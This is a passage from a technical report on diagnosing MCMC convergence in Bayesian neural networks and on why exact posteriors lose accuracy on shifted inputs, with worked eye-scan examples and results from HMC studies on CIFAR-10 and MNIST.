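R-hat and ESS use only the draws. If mode B didn't exist, four chains in mode A would produce the same kind of draws, and 0.95 would be right. No calculation on the draws can distinguish these two situations, so the diagnostics can't prove that sampling succeeded, though they can reveal failures.

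### The complexity of deciding whether a chain has converged

In *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time*, Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel (2010) proved limits that apply to every possible diagnostic, including those that analyse the sampler itself and not just its draws. They describe a chain as a circuit that takes the current state and some random bits and returns the next state. The diagnostic receives the whole circuit and a proposed number of steps, $t$.

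It only has to give a rough answer. Distance here means total variation distance. The diagnostic must return "yes" if the chain is within $1/4-\delta$ of its long-run distribution after $t$ steps, and "no" if it is still more than $1/4+\delta$ away after $ct$ steps. Between the two, either answer counts as correct. The diagnostic also receives a correct upper limit, $t_{\max}$, on the chain's mixing time, the number of steps after which the starting point hardly matters. Even so, for a chain with a known starting point, the problem is hard whenever

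$$c < \frac{t_{\max}}{4t}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{2}{1+4\delta}\right)$$

If $t = 1{,}000$, $t_{\max}$ is a million and $\delta = 0.1$, the limit on $c$ is about 89. It is already a hard problem for the diagnostic to distinguish chains that are within 0.15 of their long-run distribution after 1,000 steps from chains that are still more than 0.35 away after 89,000.

How hard depends on what the diagnostic knows:

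| Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Known starting point, with a limit on the mixing time | At least as hard as every problem in SZK, a class that computer scientists believe has no fast general solution |
| Every possible starting point, with a limit on the mixing time | coNP-hard: at least as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution |
| Every possible starting point, with no limit on the mixing time | PSPACE-complete: as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory |

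A user who knows $t_{\max}$ can run the chain for that many steps and doesn't have to determine whether a shorter run is enough, which is difficult. Nobody has a useful limit for a large neural network, so users can't do this there.

The coNP result has the same asymmetry as the clinic's example. Someone who knows two starting points from which the chain's end states still have different distributions can convince a sceptic of it. The sceptic secretly picks one of the two, runs the chain and reveals the end state, and the other person identifies the starting point more often than chance. Bhatnagar and colleagues use this kind of exchange to show that two distributions differ. Unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false, some chains that have mixed from every starting point have no comparably short demonstration that they have.

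These worst-case results show that no fast method works for every chain, but they leave open whether the chains that sample a particular network are among the hard ones. Mathematicians have directly proved bounds on the mixing time for some classes of chain, though the bounds are often too loose to be practical. A diagnostic for neural networks could exploit special structure in their posteriors, but it would need a proof that the structure exists.

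### Checking the draws against the posterior's gradient

Some partial checks use information that R-hat ignores. A sampler such as HMC already computes the gradient of the log posterior, written $s(w) = \nabla \log p(w \mid D)$ and called the score. The unknown constant $p(D)$ disappears from it, because it doesn't depend on $w$. Stein's identity links the score to averages over the posterior. For a single parameter $\theta$ and any smooth function $g$ that doesn't grow too fast,

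$$E\big[g'(\theta) + g(\theta)\,s(\theta)\big] = 0$$

If the posterior is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the score is $-\theta$, and choosing $g(\theta) = \theta$ gives $E[1-\theta^2] = 0$. Suppose every chain has the same fault and produces draws with mean 0 and variance 1/3. R-hat is near 1 because the chains agree, but the average of $1 - \theta^2$ over the draws is 2/3 instead of 0, which reveals the fault.

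The kernel Stein discrepancy (KSD) looks for the function $g$ that violates the identity most, within a large family of functions. A kernel $k(w, w')$, which measures how close two sets of weights are, defines the family. The largest violation then has a closed form:

$$\mathrm{KSD}^2 = \frac{1}{S^2}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S} k_p(w_i, w_j)$$

$$k_p(w,w') = s(w)^{\!\top} s(w')\,k + s(w)^{\!\top}\nabla_{w'}k + s(w')^{\!\top}\nabla_{w}k + \nabla_{w}\!\cdot\!\nabla_{w'}k$$

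The draws do not have to form a chain. A user could apply the check to draws from a Laplace approximation, or from a stochastic-gradient sampler whose chains all share the same bias. The check requires one gradient over the full training set for each draw, plus a comparison of every pair of draws.

*Controlling Moments with Kernel Stein Discrepancies* (2022) gives conditions on the kernel and the target under which the KSD falls to zero exactly when the draws' distribution converges to the target, so in theory the KSD can detect any error. But a small discrepancy guarantees little when there are many parameters. With ten parameters, one of the paper's bounds on the remaining error shrinks only with roughly the fifteenth root of the discrepancy, so halving the bound requires the discrepancy to fall by a factor of about 26,000. According to the paper, a better analysis might improve this dependence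 on dimension. The improvement would have to be very large for the bound to be useful for a network with millions of weights.

The KSD also barely depends on the proportions of separated modes. Suppose a posterior consists of two Gaussian modes with standard deviation 1, centred at $-5$ and $5$. If the modes have equal shares, the density at the centre of each includes a contribution from the other that is only $e^{-50}$, or about $2\times10^{-22}$, times as large as its own. Changing the shares from 50:50 to 90:10 multiplies the density near each mode by an almost constant factor, which drops out of the gradient of the log density just as $p(D)$ does. If four chains all stayed in one mode, the KSD would therefore be small, because the gradients at their draws would be almost exactly right.

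*Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018) describes the same problem in score matching, which fits a model by comparing gradients. If regions of appreciable density connect the modes, the gradients there determine the proportions, but the data must include points from those regions. For disconnected groups of data, the paper suggests fitting each group separately and weighting it by its number of points. That works when the points are a fair sample, but with MCMC the number of draws in each mode may be wrong. *Correcting Mode Proportion Bias in Generalized Bayesian Inference* (2025) proposes a weighted form of the KSD to correct errors in mode proportions, but it does so for fitting models, and reweighting the draws cannot recover a mode that has none.

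The KSD's insensitivity to missing modes is sometimes convenient, because copies of a network that differ only in the order of their hidden units make the same predictions, so the sample doesn't need all of them. But the KSD is just as insensitive to a missing mode with different predictions.

### Synthetic data from a known network

Piccioli and colleagues found a way to get one exact draw from a neural network's posterior. They choose the training inputs, draw a set of weights $w^*$ from the prior, and use that network, the teacher, to generate noisy labels. The sampler then sees only the inputs and labels. Since

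$$p(w^*)\,p(D \mid w^*) = p(D)\,p(w^* \mid D)$$

drawing the weights first and the data second gives the same joint distribution as drawing the data first and the weights from their posterior. The teacher's weights are therefore a draw from the posterior for the labels that they generated.

The test runs one chain from $w^*$ and another from an ordinary starting point, and tracks a quantity such as the test error along both. Every state of the chain from $w^*$ has the right distribution, however slowly the chain moves. The ordinary chain cannot have converged before the two curves meet, so the meeting time is a lower bound on its convergence time.

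In their main example, the network had 50 inputs, 10 hidden units and one output, with 2,084 training points. They used a Gibbs sampler, a form of MCMC that updates one group of variables at a time, and compared the estimates from several checks. For a chain that started with all variables at zero, the score averaged over the first layer's weights was fluctuating around zero after 20 steps. This check, which is Stein's identity with a constant $g$, was far too easy to satisfy. R-hat, computed on the outputs of this chain and the one started from $w^*$, settled near 1 at about step 60,000. The test errors of the two chains merged only at about step 100,000.

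They then started two chains from random weights. Both got stuck at a test error of about 0.001, well above that of the chain started from the teacher's weights. R-hat between the two stuck chains dropped close to 1 and stayed there. A user without the teacher's weights would have seen stable chains that agreed with each other.

In a further experiment they generated 72 datasets and gave each sampler five and a half hours per run. All the samplers converged less often when the assumed label noise was lower. A sampler's speed when it converges is a poor guide to how often it fails. HMC on the usual form of the posterior was the fastest in successful runs, at about 130 seconds on average, but it converged about 20% less often than the Gibbs sampler, which took about 3,200 seconds.

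The method requires synthetic labels, a serious limitation that Piccioli and colleagues state at the outset. With real handwritten digits, they could only check whether the test error had stopped changing. A clinic could use its own scans as inputs, but the labels would come from a random network and might produce a posterior with quite different modes.

Testing on a single synthetic dataset can also miss a mode. If the dataset's posterior resembles the one in the clinic's example, the teacher lies in mode A half the time. In those cases, a chain that starts in mode A would be consistent with the teacher, and mode B would go undetected.

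#### Simulation-based calibration

Repeating the test on many synthetic datasets removes that weakness. Sean Talts and colleagues described this procedure in 2018 as simulation-based calibration. For each dataset, the user draws a teacher from the prior, generates the labels, and runs the sampler. The user then picks a quantity, such as the predicted probability for one scan, and ranks the teacher's value among the values from the sampler's draws. With 99 nearly independent draws from the exact posterior, the teacher's value is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks. The ranks cluster at both ends if the draws are too narrow, and toward one end if the draws are biased.

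Suppose every synthetic dataset produces two equal modes and the sampler uses one chain, which lands in mode A 90% of the time. The teacher lies in mode B half the time, so its prediction falls below every draw in about 45% of the datasets, compared with 1% for a correct sampler. Twenty datasets would be enough to expose the problem.

The sampler must complete a full run for each dataset. Each chain took 12 days for the CIFAR-10 network in the HMC study, and at that rate even 20 datasets would take eight months.

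The ranks also measure only average performance over datasets generated from the prior, so a sampler can pass and still fail on the labels at hand. Even a sampler that ignores the data and returns fresh draws from the prior can pass, because the teacher's prediction comes from the prior too and is equally likely to take any rank among them. A user can catch this by also ranking a quantity that depends on the data, such as the likelihood.

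The procedure is useful for shifted inputs because the teacher supplies the true probability for any input, so the user can rank the prediction for a scan from an unfamiliar camera. This would test the sampler's computation away from the training data, but only when the model's assumptions hold.

| Check | What it needs | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-hat and ESS | Several chains | Chains that disagree; averages over too few effective draws | Modes that no chain visits; a bias that all the chains share |
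| Kernel Stein discrepancy | The gradient of the log posterior at every draw | Draws with the wrong shape within a mode, even if all the chains agree | Wrong proportions of separated modes; many errors in high dimension |
| One dataset from a known network | Synthetic labels and a chain from the known weights | Ordinary starting points from which chains get stuck | Modes that neither chain visits; failures that occur only with the real labels |
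| Simulation-based calibration | Many synthetic datasets, with a full run on each | Biases, wrong widths and wrong mode proportions, on average | Failures that occur only with the real labels; a sampler that ignores the data, unless the ranked quantity depends on them |

### What a reference posterior adds

None of these checks gives the size of the error in the predictions for real data. A reference posterior does, provided that its own draws are right. Izmailov and colleagues used their HMC draws in this way to score cheaper methods. Their study measures agreement, the share of test images for which a method and HMC choose the same label, and the average total variation distance between the two sets of predicted probabilities:

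$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{2}\sum_{j}\big|\hat p(y=j \mid x_i) - p(y=j \mid x_i)\big|$$

Here $\hat p$ comes from HMC and $p$ from the other method. The row for HMC compares one of its chains with the other two combined.

| Method | Agreement, clean images | Distance, clean images | Agreement, corrupted images | Distance, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, one chain | 94.0% | 0.074 | 86.0% | 0.133 |
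| Stochastic-gradient sampler with momentum and cyclical steps | 92.7% | 0.099 | 80.9% | 0.194 |
| The same, with steps rescaled for each weight | 91.0% | 0.111 | 79.7% | 0.205 |
| Stochastic-gradient sampler with momentum | 92.0% | 0.109 | 79.0% | 0.203 |
| Standard stochastic-gradient sampler | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.0% | 0.214 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 91.5% | 0.115 | 79.3% | 0.220 |
| Variational inference | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.5% | 0.245 |
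| Single network | 85.5% | 0.190 | 72.0% | 0.334 |

On clean images, the best stochastic-gradient sampler agreed with HMC almost as closely as HMC's own chains agreed with each other. According to the paper's text, the ensemble was closer to HMC on clean images than the two simpler stochastic-gradient samplers were, but in the paper's table it is slightly further away. On corrupted images, every method moved further from HMC, and the gap between the best method and a single HMC chain grew from about one percentage point to five.

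These figures also show that accuracy is a poor measure of fidelity. The standard stochastic-gradient sampler classified 89.3% of the clean images correctly and HMC 89.6%, but their predicted labels differed on 8.5% of the images.

For abstention, the distance is the more useful of the two measures because the probability of any one label can differ by at most the distance for that image. Under corruption, the best sampler's confidence in a given label was therefore off by at most 0.19 on average, an error that can easily move a score across a threshold. But neither measure counts how often two methods make the same decision to answer or abstain. In the study's entropy histograms for clean images, single networks, ensembles and variational inference were all more confident than HMC, so they would probably answer more often with the same threshold on the top averaged probability.

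#### The 2021 competition

The HMC draws then became the standard for a public contest at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. According to the website of the NeurIPS BDL competition (2021), there had until then been no way to know whether approximate methods worked as intended. Entrants had to use prescribed networks, and the organisers compared their predictions with HMC's. One track used only CIFAR-10, while the other also covered medical images and small regression problems. The organisers later released the draws and the scoring script.

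*Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022), the official account of the competition, reports hundreds of submissions and says that every winning entry approximated several modes of the posterior instead of one. An early version of the method in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024) took first place by combining several variational approximations. On CIFAR-10, that paper reports 78.7% agreement with HMC and a distance of 0.198 for the winner, against 77.8% and 0.219 for the runner-up. Even the winner therefore chose a different label from HMC on more than a fifth of the images. The runner-up did slightly better on a set of medical images, with 89.0% agreement against 88.4%. The competition's CIFAR-10 scores are not comparable with the table above because it used a different network from the 2021 study.

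### How far to trust the reference

A reference posterior can contain the same kind of error as the methods it is used to evaluate. If the HMC chains had all missed mode B in the clinic's example, the reference would give the scan a probability of 0.95. A method that found both modes and returned the exact probability of 0.55 would then have a distance of 0.40, while a method that also missed mode B would have a perfect score of zero.

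Izmailov and colleagues used long trajectories and several long chains to reduce this risk, but they could not rule it out. Because their own chains showed 14% disagreement on corrupted images, some of the apparent error under shift of a method that uses less compute must come from noise in the reference.

The chains' starting points also affect the reference. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) used HMC as its reference for small networks and started every chain at the optimum of a variational approximation, to help it find a mode quickly. This makes the reference more likely to end up in the same mode as the approximation. The paper also warns that its HMC draws may be slightly less reliable for deeper networks.

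A reference posterior also applies to only one model and one training set. A sampler's match to the 2021 draws is encouraging for similar networks, but it can't be used to certify the sampler's accuracy on the posterior of a clinic's own classifier.

It is less clear whether a better reference has appeared since. Sommer and Rügamer cite 2024 work by Marek and colleagues that covers the same classes of model and puts much more emphasis on running many chains in parallel. But in 2026 Sommer and Rügamer were still urging researchers to build standard collections of posterior draws for testing samplers, which suggests that no successor had become established.

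### Held-out performance in place of a certificate

Sommer and Rügamer accept that nobody can guarantee convergence, so they call sampling an approximate method and justify it by its results. They say their goal is "not asymptotic perfection" but a better and more trustworthy approximation.

Recent papers report several comparisons involving sampled networks. On CIFAR-10, a sampled network with 11 million weights gave the correct label an average log probability of −0.26, compared with −0.30 for a deep ensemble. These correspond to typical probabilities of 77% and 74%. Accuracy was 91% for the sampled network and 90% for the ensemble. With a 22-million-weight image model on another dataset, the typical probability rose from 37% to 46% while accuracy stayed at 77%. In a small regression problem on aerofoil noise, a deep ensemble needed 35 members to match a single sampling chain.

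The evidence is good but uneven. In a network with 73 million weights, sampling gave an average loss of 0.31, compared with 0.56 for a method that averages the weights along one training run. The comparison did not include an ensemble. Compared with a single trained model, sampling 218 million weights of a language model improved its detection of unfamiliar text from 0.80 to 0.95, on a scale where 0.5 is chance, but raised its loss on English text from 4.20 to 4.40.

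There is a strong argument for judging a system by its error rate on labelled data, because that rate includes the effects of a missed mode, a biased sampler and a wrong model. None of the checks on the sampler can detect a wrong model. A clinic that measures a low error rate on a large random sample of its own scans has good evidence that the rate will be low on similar scans, whether or not the sampler's chains have converged.

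The argument depends on the new scans being similar. The HMC study allows a direct test, because its authors trained every method on clean CIFAR-10 images and then measured accuracy on both clean and corrupted ones:

| Method | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| Stochastic-gradient sampler with momentum and cyclical steps | 89.6% | 76.4% |
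| Stochastic-gradient sampler with momentum | 89.4% | 78.2% |
| Standard stochastic-gradient sampler | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Stochastic-gradient sampler with momentum, cyclical steps and rescaling | 87.5% | 73.4% |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 71.0% |

On the clean images, the standard stochastic-gradient sampler and HMC differed by 0.3 percentage points, which is about as large as the variation between runs. A user who relied on those images would have had no reason to prefer the stochastic-gradient sampler. On the corrupted images, it was ahead by eight points. HMC's error rate almost tripled, from 10% to 29%, while the stochastic-gradient sampler's doubled.

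Clean accuracy partly predicted accuracy after the shift among the seven methods that use less compute than HMC, with a rank correlation of 0.71. Including HMC reduces the correlation to 0.14. HMC followed the posterior most closely, so a user could not have fixed this by demanding better convergence. The table shows accuracy over all images, not selective risk, but a system that abstains starts from these same predictions and would have to use its confidence scores to identify many more errors after the shift.

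Testing on another shift in advance would help only if that shift resembled the one to come. Izmailov and colleagues checked how well each method's confidence separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the known classes. In random pairs with one image from each set, HMC gave the house number lower confidence 88% of the time, and the deep ensemble did so 85% of the time. HMC looks safer on that test, but its error rate on corrupted images was 29%, compared with 23% for the ensemble.

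## Why an exact posterior can still fail on shifted inputs

With unlimited exact draws from the posterior, the only remaining error would be $p_{\text{post}} - p^*$, the difference between the posterior's predicted probability and the actual frequency of the label. This difference can be large on shifted inputs.

### Accuracy on corrupted images

The main evidence comes from the HMC study by Izmailov and colleagues. HMC matched or beat every other method on clean CIFAR-10 images but was the least accurate on corrupted ones. Averaged over all corruptions, it was about as accurate as a single trained network, but the single network was more accurate at high corruption intensities.

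For some corruptions the gap was very wide. A follow-up paper, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021), reports that HMC correctly classified 44% of images with the strongest pixelation, while the single network correctly classified 69%. A person could still recognise the objects in these images.

Too few draws are unlikely to explain HMC's poor accuracy on shifted inputs. In the follow-up, its accuracy on artificially brightened images of handwritten digits was 23.7% with 10 draws and 23.4% with 1,200. Extra draws helped more on other corruptions. With a stripe across the digits, accuracy rose from 28% to 38%, still far below the 98% on clean digits. The follow-up also gives a mathematical explanation that holds for the exact posterior, so a better sampler would not solve the problem.

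### A feature that never varies in training

In MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, many pixels near the border are black in every training image. The labels therefore contain no information about the weights attached to those pixels.

The same thing can happen with eye scans. Suppose that a linear classifier uses two features of each scan: $x_1$, which is informative, and $x_2$, the brightness of a border pixel that the clinic's camera always leaves black. The score is $s = u x_1 + v x_2$, and the probability of disease is $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. Both weights have independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and variance $\alpha^2$. Since $x_2 = 0$ in every training scan, $v$ drops out of the likelihood:

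$$p(u, v \mid D) \propto p(u)\,p(v)\prod_i p(y_i \mid u\,x_{i1}) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p(v \mid D) = p(v) = \mathcal N(0, \alpha^2)$$

However many scans the clinic collects, the posterior for $v$ stays equal to the prior, so every draw contains a random value of $v$. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights instead searches for the single most plausible setting, which is $v = 0$.

Now a new camera produces scans with $x_2 = c$. The score's variance over the posterior is

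$$\mathrm{Var}(s) = x_1^2\,\mathrm{Var}(u \mid D) + c^2\alpha^2$$

The last term was zero for all the training scans and grows with the square of the new brightness. Take a scan for which $u x_1$ is almost exactly 3. The single trained classifier ignores the border pixel, while the Bayesian average becomes less confident:

| Standard deviation of the border pixel's contribution, $c\alpha$ | Single trained classifier | Draws that favour "healthy" | Averaged probability of disease |
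|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0% | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 7% | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 27% | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 38% | 0.62 |

The averaged label is "disease" in every row, because $v$ is equally likely to be positive or negative and its effects never move the average across one half. In this model, the new camera lowers the classifier's confidence but not its accuracy. With a threshold of 0.8, the system would abstain in the last two rows. The follow-up proves a similar result for linear regression, where the averaged prediction equals that of the single trained model and only the variance grows.

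We cannot tell from the training data whether the extra uncertainty is useful. If the border pixel records stray light, abstaining discards a correct answer, but if its brightness is related to the disease, the single classifier's 95% has no basis.

### How a non-linear network loses accuracy

A hidden unit breaks the symmetry that protected the linear model. Suppose the score is

$$s = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + v x_2) - 1.5$$

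With a black border pixel, the classifier gives a healthy scan with $x_1 = 0$ a disease probability of 0.18 and a diseased scan with $x_1 = 1$ a probability of 0.82. If the border pixel is very bright, the probability depends almost entirely on the sign of $v$. In half the draws, $v$ is negative, so the unit outputs zero and the probability is 0.18. In the other half, the unit's output is huge and the probability is close to 1. The average is 0.59 for both scans, so the classifier now labels the healthy one as diseased.

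The follow-up proves a more general version for networks with such units. Under mild conditions, once the new feature is large enough, the class that a draw predicts no longer depends on the rest of the image.

This can also happen when individual features vary. If two pixels always have the same brightness in training, the data constrain the sum of their weights but not the difference, which keeps its prior distribution. The same holds for any combination of features that is constant across the training set. A convolutional network applies the same small filter all over the image, so the combination must be constant across all the patches that the filter covers.

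Izmailov and colleagues tested this on MNIST by adding noise only along chosen directions. Along the 50 directions in which the training images vary most, HMC and a single trained network were similarly robust. Along the 50 in which the images vary least, the single network was barely affected, while HMC's accuracy fell sharply. In those directions, HMC's first-layer weights almost exactly followed their prior distribution, while the trained network's were close to zero. This is convincing evidence for the mechanism, at least for noise. It also fits the finding that HMC did relatively well when the digits were moved, rotated or sheared, since those changes leave most of these constant combinations intact.

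Very small training sets should cause the same problem, since more combinations are constant by chance. With 50 training digits, HMC reached 53% accuracy and the single network 66%. With 1,000, both reached 90%.

### Why cheaper approximations can do better

Deep ensemble members are trained in the ordinary way and have small weights in the unconstrained directions, so the ensemble largely avoids the problem. Monte Carlo dropout also starts from such a network.

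Variational inference with independent weights can avoid the exact posterior's failure on shifted inputs because its approximation is inaccurate. If two pixels are always equal in the training data, the exact posterior is narrow for the sum of their weights and wide for the difference. Independent Gaussians cannot have that shape, because keeping the sum narrow requires making each weight narrow, which also makes the difference narrow. A Gaussian fit that allowed correlations would reproduce the wide direction and its problems. Independent weights would also do so for a pixel that is always black in the training data.

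The follow-up compares the methods on MNIST using a network with two hidden layers:

| Test digits | Single trained network | Variational, independent weights | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Changed scale | 77.6% | 70.5% | 69.5% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |
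| Edges only | 68.0% | 70.0% | 63.3% |

The explanation is incomplete because the follow-up does not analyse the standard stochastic-gradient sampler, which was the most accurate method on corrupted CIFAR-10. If that sampler had explored the posterior fully, its draws would also contain random weights in the unconstrained directions. Izmailov and colleagues suggest in the HMC study that gains from Bayesian methods on corrupted data may indicate a poor approximation to the posterior.

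### Misspecification and confident errors

A misspecified model often has low posterior uncertainty even where its predictions are wrong. Suppose the true relation is $y = x^2$ and we fit a straight line to inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best line is $y = x - 1/6$, which predicts about 2.8 at $x = 3$, where the true value is 9. As data accumulate, the posterior narrows around this line. Draws from it agree more and more closely on the wrong value, so their spread doesn't reveal the error.

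With the constant feature, the posterior stays too wide. Ordinary training finds a good solution, so the network can represent one, and Izmailov and colleagues therefore treat the problem as separate from misspecification. Under a broader definition that includes the prior, it is also misspecification, because a Gaussian of equal width for every weight gives a border pixel as much influence as any other pixel. A system can abstain on the healthy scan, which has a predicted disease probability of 0.59, but when all the draws agree on a wrong prediction, their agreement gives no grounds for abstaining.

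### Foreign images and the missing test of abstention

Lower accuracy on shifted inputs therefore need not mean worse abstention, as long as confidence falls on the inputs that the network gets wrong. The HMC study offers a partial test, which includes the earlier comparison with house numbers. The scores are areas under the ROC curve, meaning the share of random pairs in which the foreign image receives the lower confidence:

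| Source of the foreign images | HMC | Deep ensemble | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (other kinds of object) | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.858 | 0.882 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.881 | 0.853 | 0.967 | 0.991 |

HMC was slightly ahead of the ensemble on both CIFAR-100 and house numbers, even though its accuracy on corrupted images was six points lower. Its lead on CIFAR-100 was only 0.004, and the study gives no margin of error for it. ODIN and the Mahalanobis method, which are specialised detectors, did far better than HMC or the ensemble on house numbers.

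These figures support the idea that HMC's confidence falls on unfamiliar inputs, but they provide little evidence about corrupted images. HMC classified 71% of the corrupted images correctly, and a useful score would have to separate those from the rest.

The HMC study and the follow-up both report accuracy, the log probability of the true label and the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, but neither measured selective risk. In the follow-up's tests on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, HMC had better log probability and calibration error on average than a single network. At strong corruption it was much worse than a deep ensemble, and on the most heavily pixelated images it was worse even than the single network. These results do not show how well HMC would perform with abstention, because calibration error can be small even when the confidence score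 ranks inputs poorly.

However, accuracy limits coverage. For a selective risk of 5%, at least 95% of the answers must be correct. Even if HMC's scores ranked the corrupted images perfectly, it could answer at most $0.709/0.95$, or 75%, of them. The ensemble's limit is 81%. An exact posterior could therefore answer fewer inputs at the same selective risk.

### Priors matched to the training inputs

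One remedy is to give less prior variance to weights in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. Izmailov and colleagues call their version the EmpCov prior. It replaces the usual prior on the first-layer weights with

$$p(w^{(1)}) = \mathcal N(0,\; a\Sigma + \epsilon I)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, $a$ sets the scale and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The variance for the border pixel's weight is then only $\epsilon$, and the new camera adds $c^2\epsilon$ to the variance of the score instead of $c^2\alpha^2$.

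For a convolutional network on MNIST, the new prior raised HMC's accuracy under Gaussian noise from 33% to 58%. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it brought HMC roughly level with deep ensembles on the two probability measures. But it gave no real improvement on MNIST images with added brightness or fog, and HMC still did worse than a single network on low-contrast CIFAR-10 images.

Brightness and fog raise an image's average intensity, which shifts a filter's output in proportion to the sum of the filter's weights. The follow-up therefore also tries a prior that pulls this sum towards zero. This prior greatly improved accuracy with brightness and fog but did not help with Gaussian noise.

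The EmpCov prior assumes that directions that vary little in training are irrelevant to the label and that directions that vary a lot remain informative. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging* tests a case where the second assumption fails. Ten pixels identified the digit perfectly in the training images but not in the test images. In the network without convolutions, the EmpCov prior lowered accuracy from 91% to 87% and the average log probability of the true label from −0.60 to −1.15.

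The prior can also keep a model from abstaining when it should. In the linear example, a very small $\epsilon$ would return the confidence to 0.95 for any moderate value of $c$, which is the right response to stray light. But if the border pixel carried real information, the prior would have removed the only warning. The follow-up does not test whether networks with this prior still detect foreign images.

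### Sharpening the posterior

Another remedy raises the posterior density to a power:

$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \big(p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\big)^{1/T}$$

At temperature $T = 1$, this is the ordinary posterior. A lower temperature gives a "cold" posterior, which concentrates on the most plausible weights. For the border pixel, the distribution of $v$ becomes $\mathcal N(0, T\alpha^2)$, so $T = 0.01$ reduces its standard deviation by a factor of ten. With $c\alpha = 5$, the averaged probability rises from 0.71 back to about 0.95.

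In a small MNIST experiment, the HMC study compared networks on digits with heavy Gaussian noise. The single trained network was right almost 60% of the time, while an individual HMC draw was right only about 20% of the time. Lowering the posterior temperature to 0.001 eliminated this difference. The follow-up tested a temperature of 0.01 on more corruptions. Accuracy improved with some kinds of noise but fell with brightness and stripes on MNIST, and the average gain was small. On CIFAR-10, cold posteriors also made the network noticeably worse on clean images.

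Cooling relies on the assumption that the weights most plausible given the training data are also the safest after a shift. Unlike EmpCov, it narrows the posterior in every direction, including those where the posterior is wide because different solutions are plausible. It would therefore tend to reduce disagreement between sampled models on unfamiliar inputs, whether or not their answers were right.

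#### The dispute over cold posteriors

Researchers disagree about why cooling helps even without a shift. In 2020, Wenzel and colleagues argued that Bayesian networks need it to match ordinary training, and suggested that the standard Gaussian priors were inadequate. In the HMC study, Izmailov and colleagues blame data augmentation instead, the practice of training on randomly altered copies of each image. They reran Wenzel's code on CIFAR-10 with and without it:

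| Network | Accuracy at $T = 1$ | Accuracy at $T = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation, with augmentation | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Filter response normalisation, with augmentation | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| Batch normalisation, no augmentation | 86.9% | 85.2% |
| Filter response normalisation, no augmentation | 84.3% | 80.8% |

Cooling the posterior (lowering its temperature) helped only when the training data were augmented, regardless of the type of normalisation. This is possibly because the altered copies act as extra data, which should narrow the posterior, but the usual likelihood does not count them, so cooling narrows it instead. Noise from small batches may also matter, because it can spread the sampler's draws too widely, and a lower temperature would partly correct that.

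The experiment is strong evidence that augmentation matters for this network, but it does not show that the priors are adequate. The accuracy figures are for clean images, and the border pixel example shows that a prior can be harmless on clean images but damaging after a shift. HMC also lost accuracy on corrupted images even though the study used no augmentation, so the benefit of cooling there must have a different cause.

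### A prior that changes with each new input

An ordinary posterior depends only on the training data, so it is the same for a familiar scan and a strange one. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, a paper presented at NeurIPS, let the prior depend on the new input $x^*$ as well. With two possible labels, their prior is

$$p(w \mid x_{1:N}, x^*) \propto \prod_{x \,\in\, \{x_1,\dots,x_N,\,x^*\}} p(y=1 \mid x, w)\; p(y=0 \mid x, w)$$

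Each factor is largest when the two labels are equally likely, so the prior favours weights that make the network uncertain about every input. The labels counteract this for the training inputs. The new input has no label, so its prediction becomes more certain only if the training data constrain it.

For the border pixel, the training scans do not constrain $v$, so the only factor in the formula that affects it is the one for the new scan, $\sigma(s)\,\sigma(-s)$. This factor is a density for $s$ that is symmetric about zero, so the averaged probability of disease is exactly 0.5 for any nonzero $c$. The adaptive prior, applied exactly, would therefore make the system abstain even when the pixel is only slightly bright, whereas the fixed Gaussian prior lowers confidence gradually as the pixel gets brighter.

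In practice the method is less sensitive because it applies the idea only to the network's final layer. Slavutsky and Blei first train a network in the ordinary way and freeze the earlier layers. A second network then takes the new input's features and a summary of the training set, and outputs a Gaussian over the final layer's weights. If ordinary training has made the frozen layers ignore a border pixel, making that pixel bright will hardly change the features, so the method will have little evidence of the shift.

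The second network also needs examples of shifts to learn from. Slavutsky and Blei draw many small random samples from the training set, some of which differ from the whole by chance. Their main guarantee is that, with enough samples, at least one will resemble the future inputs if those inputs fall within the range of the training data. This covers a clinic whose patients become older on average, if it already has some older patients, but not a pixel that was black in every training scan and later becomes bright, since no sample of the training scans can show that pixel bright.

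The experiments mostly use shifts of the covered kind. For three types of corruption, 10% of the training images and 90% of the test images were corrupted. The method was more accurate than three rival methods on all of these tests, and on three tests with face photographs in which a common attribute became rare. The main results on real data are accuracy and error size, not how well the uncertainty identified mistakes. The rival methods measure distance from the training data, and did not include HMC or deep ensembles.

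#### A test on children's hearts

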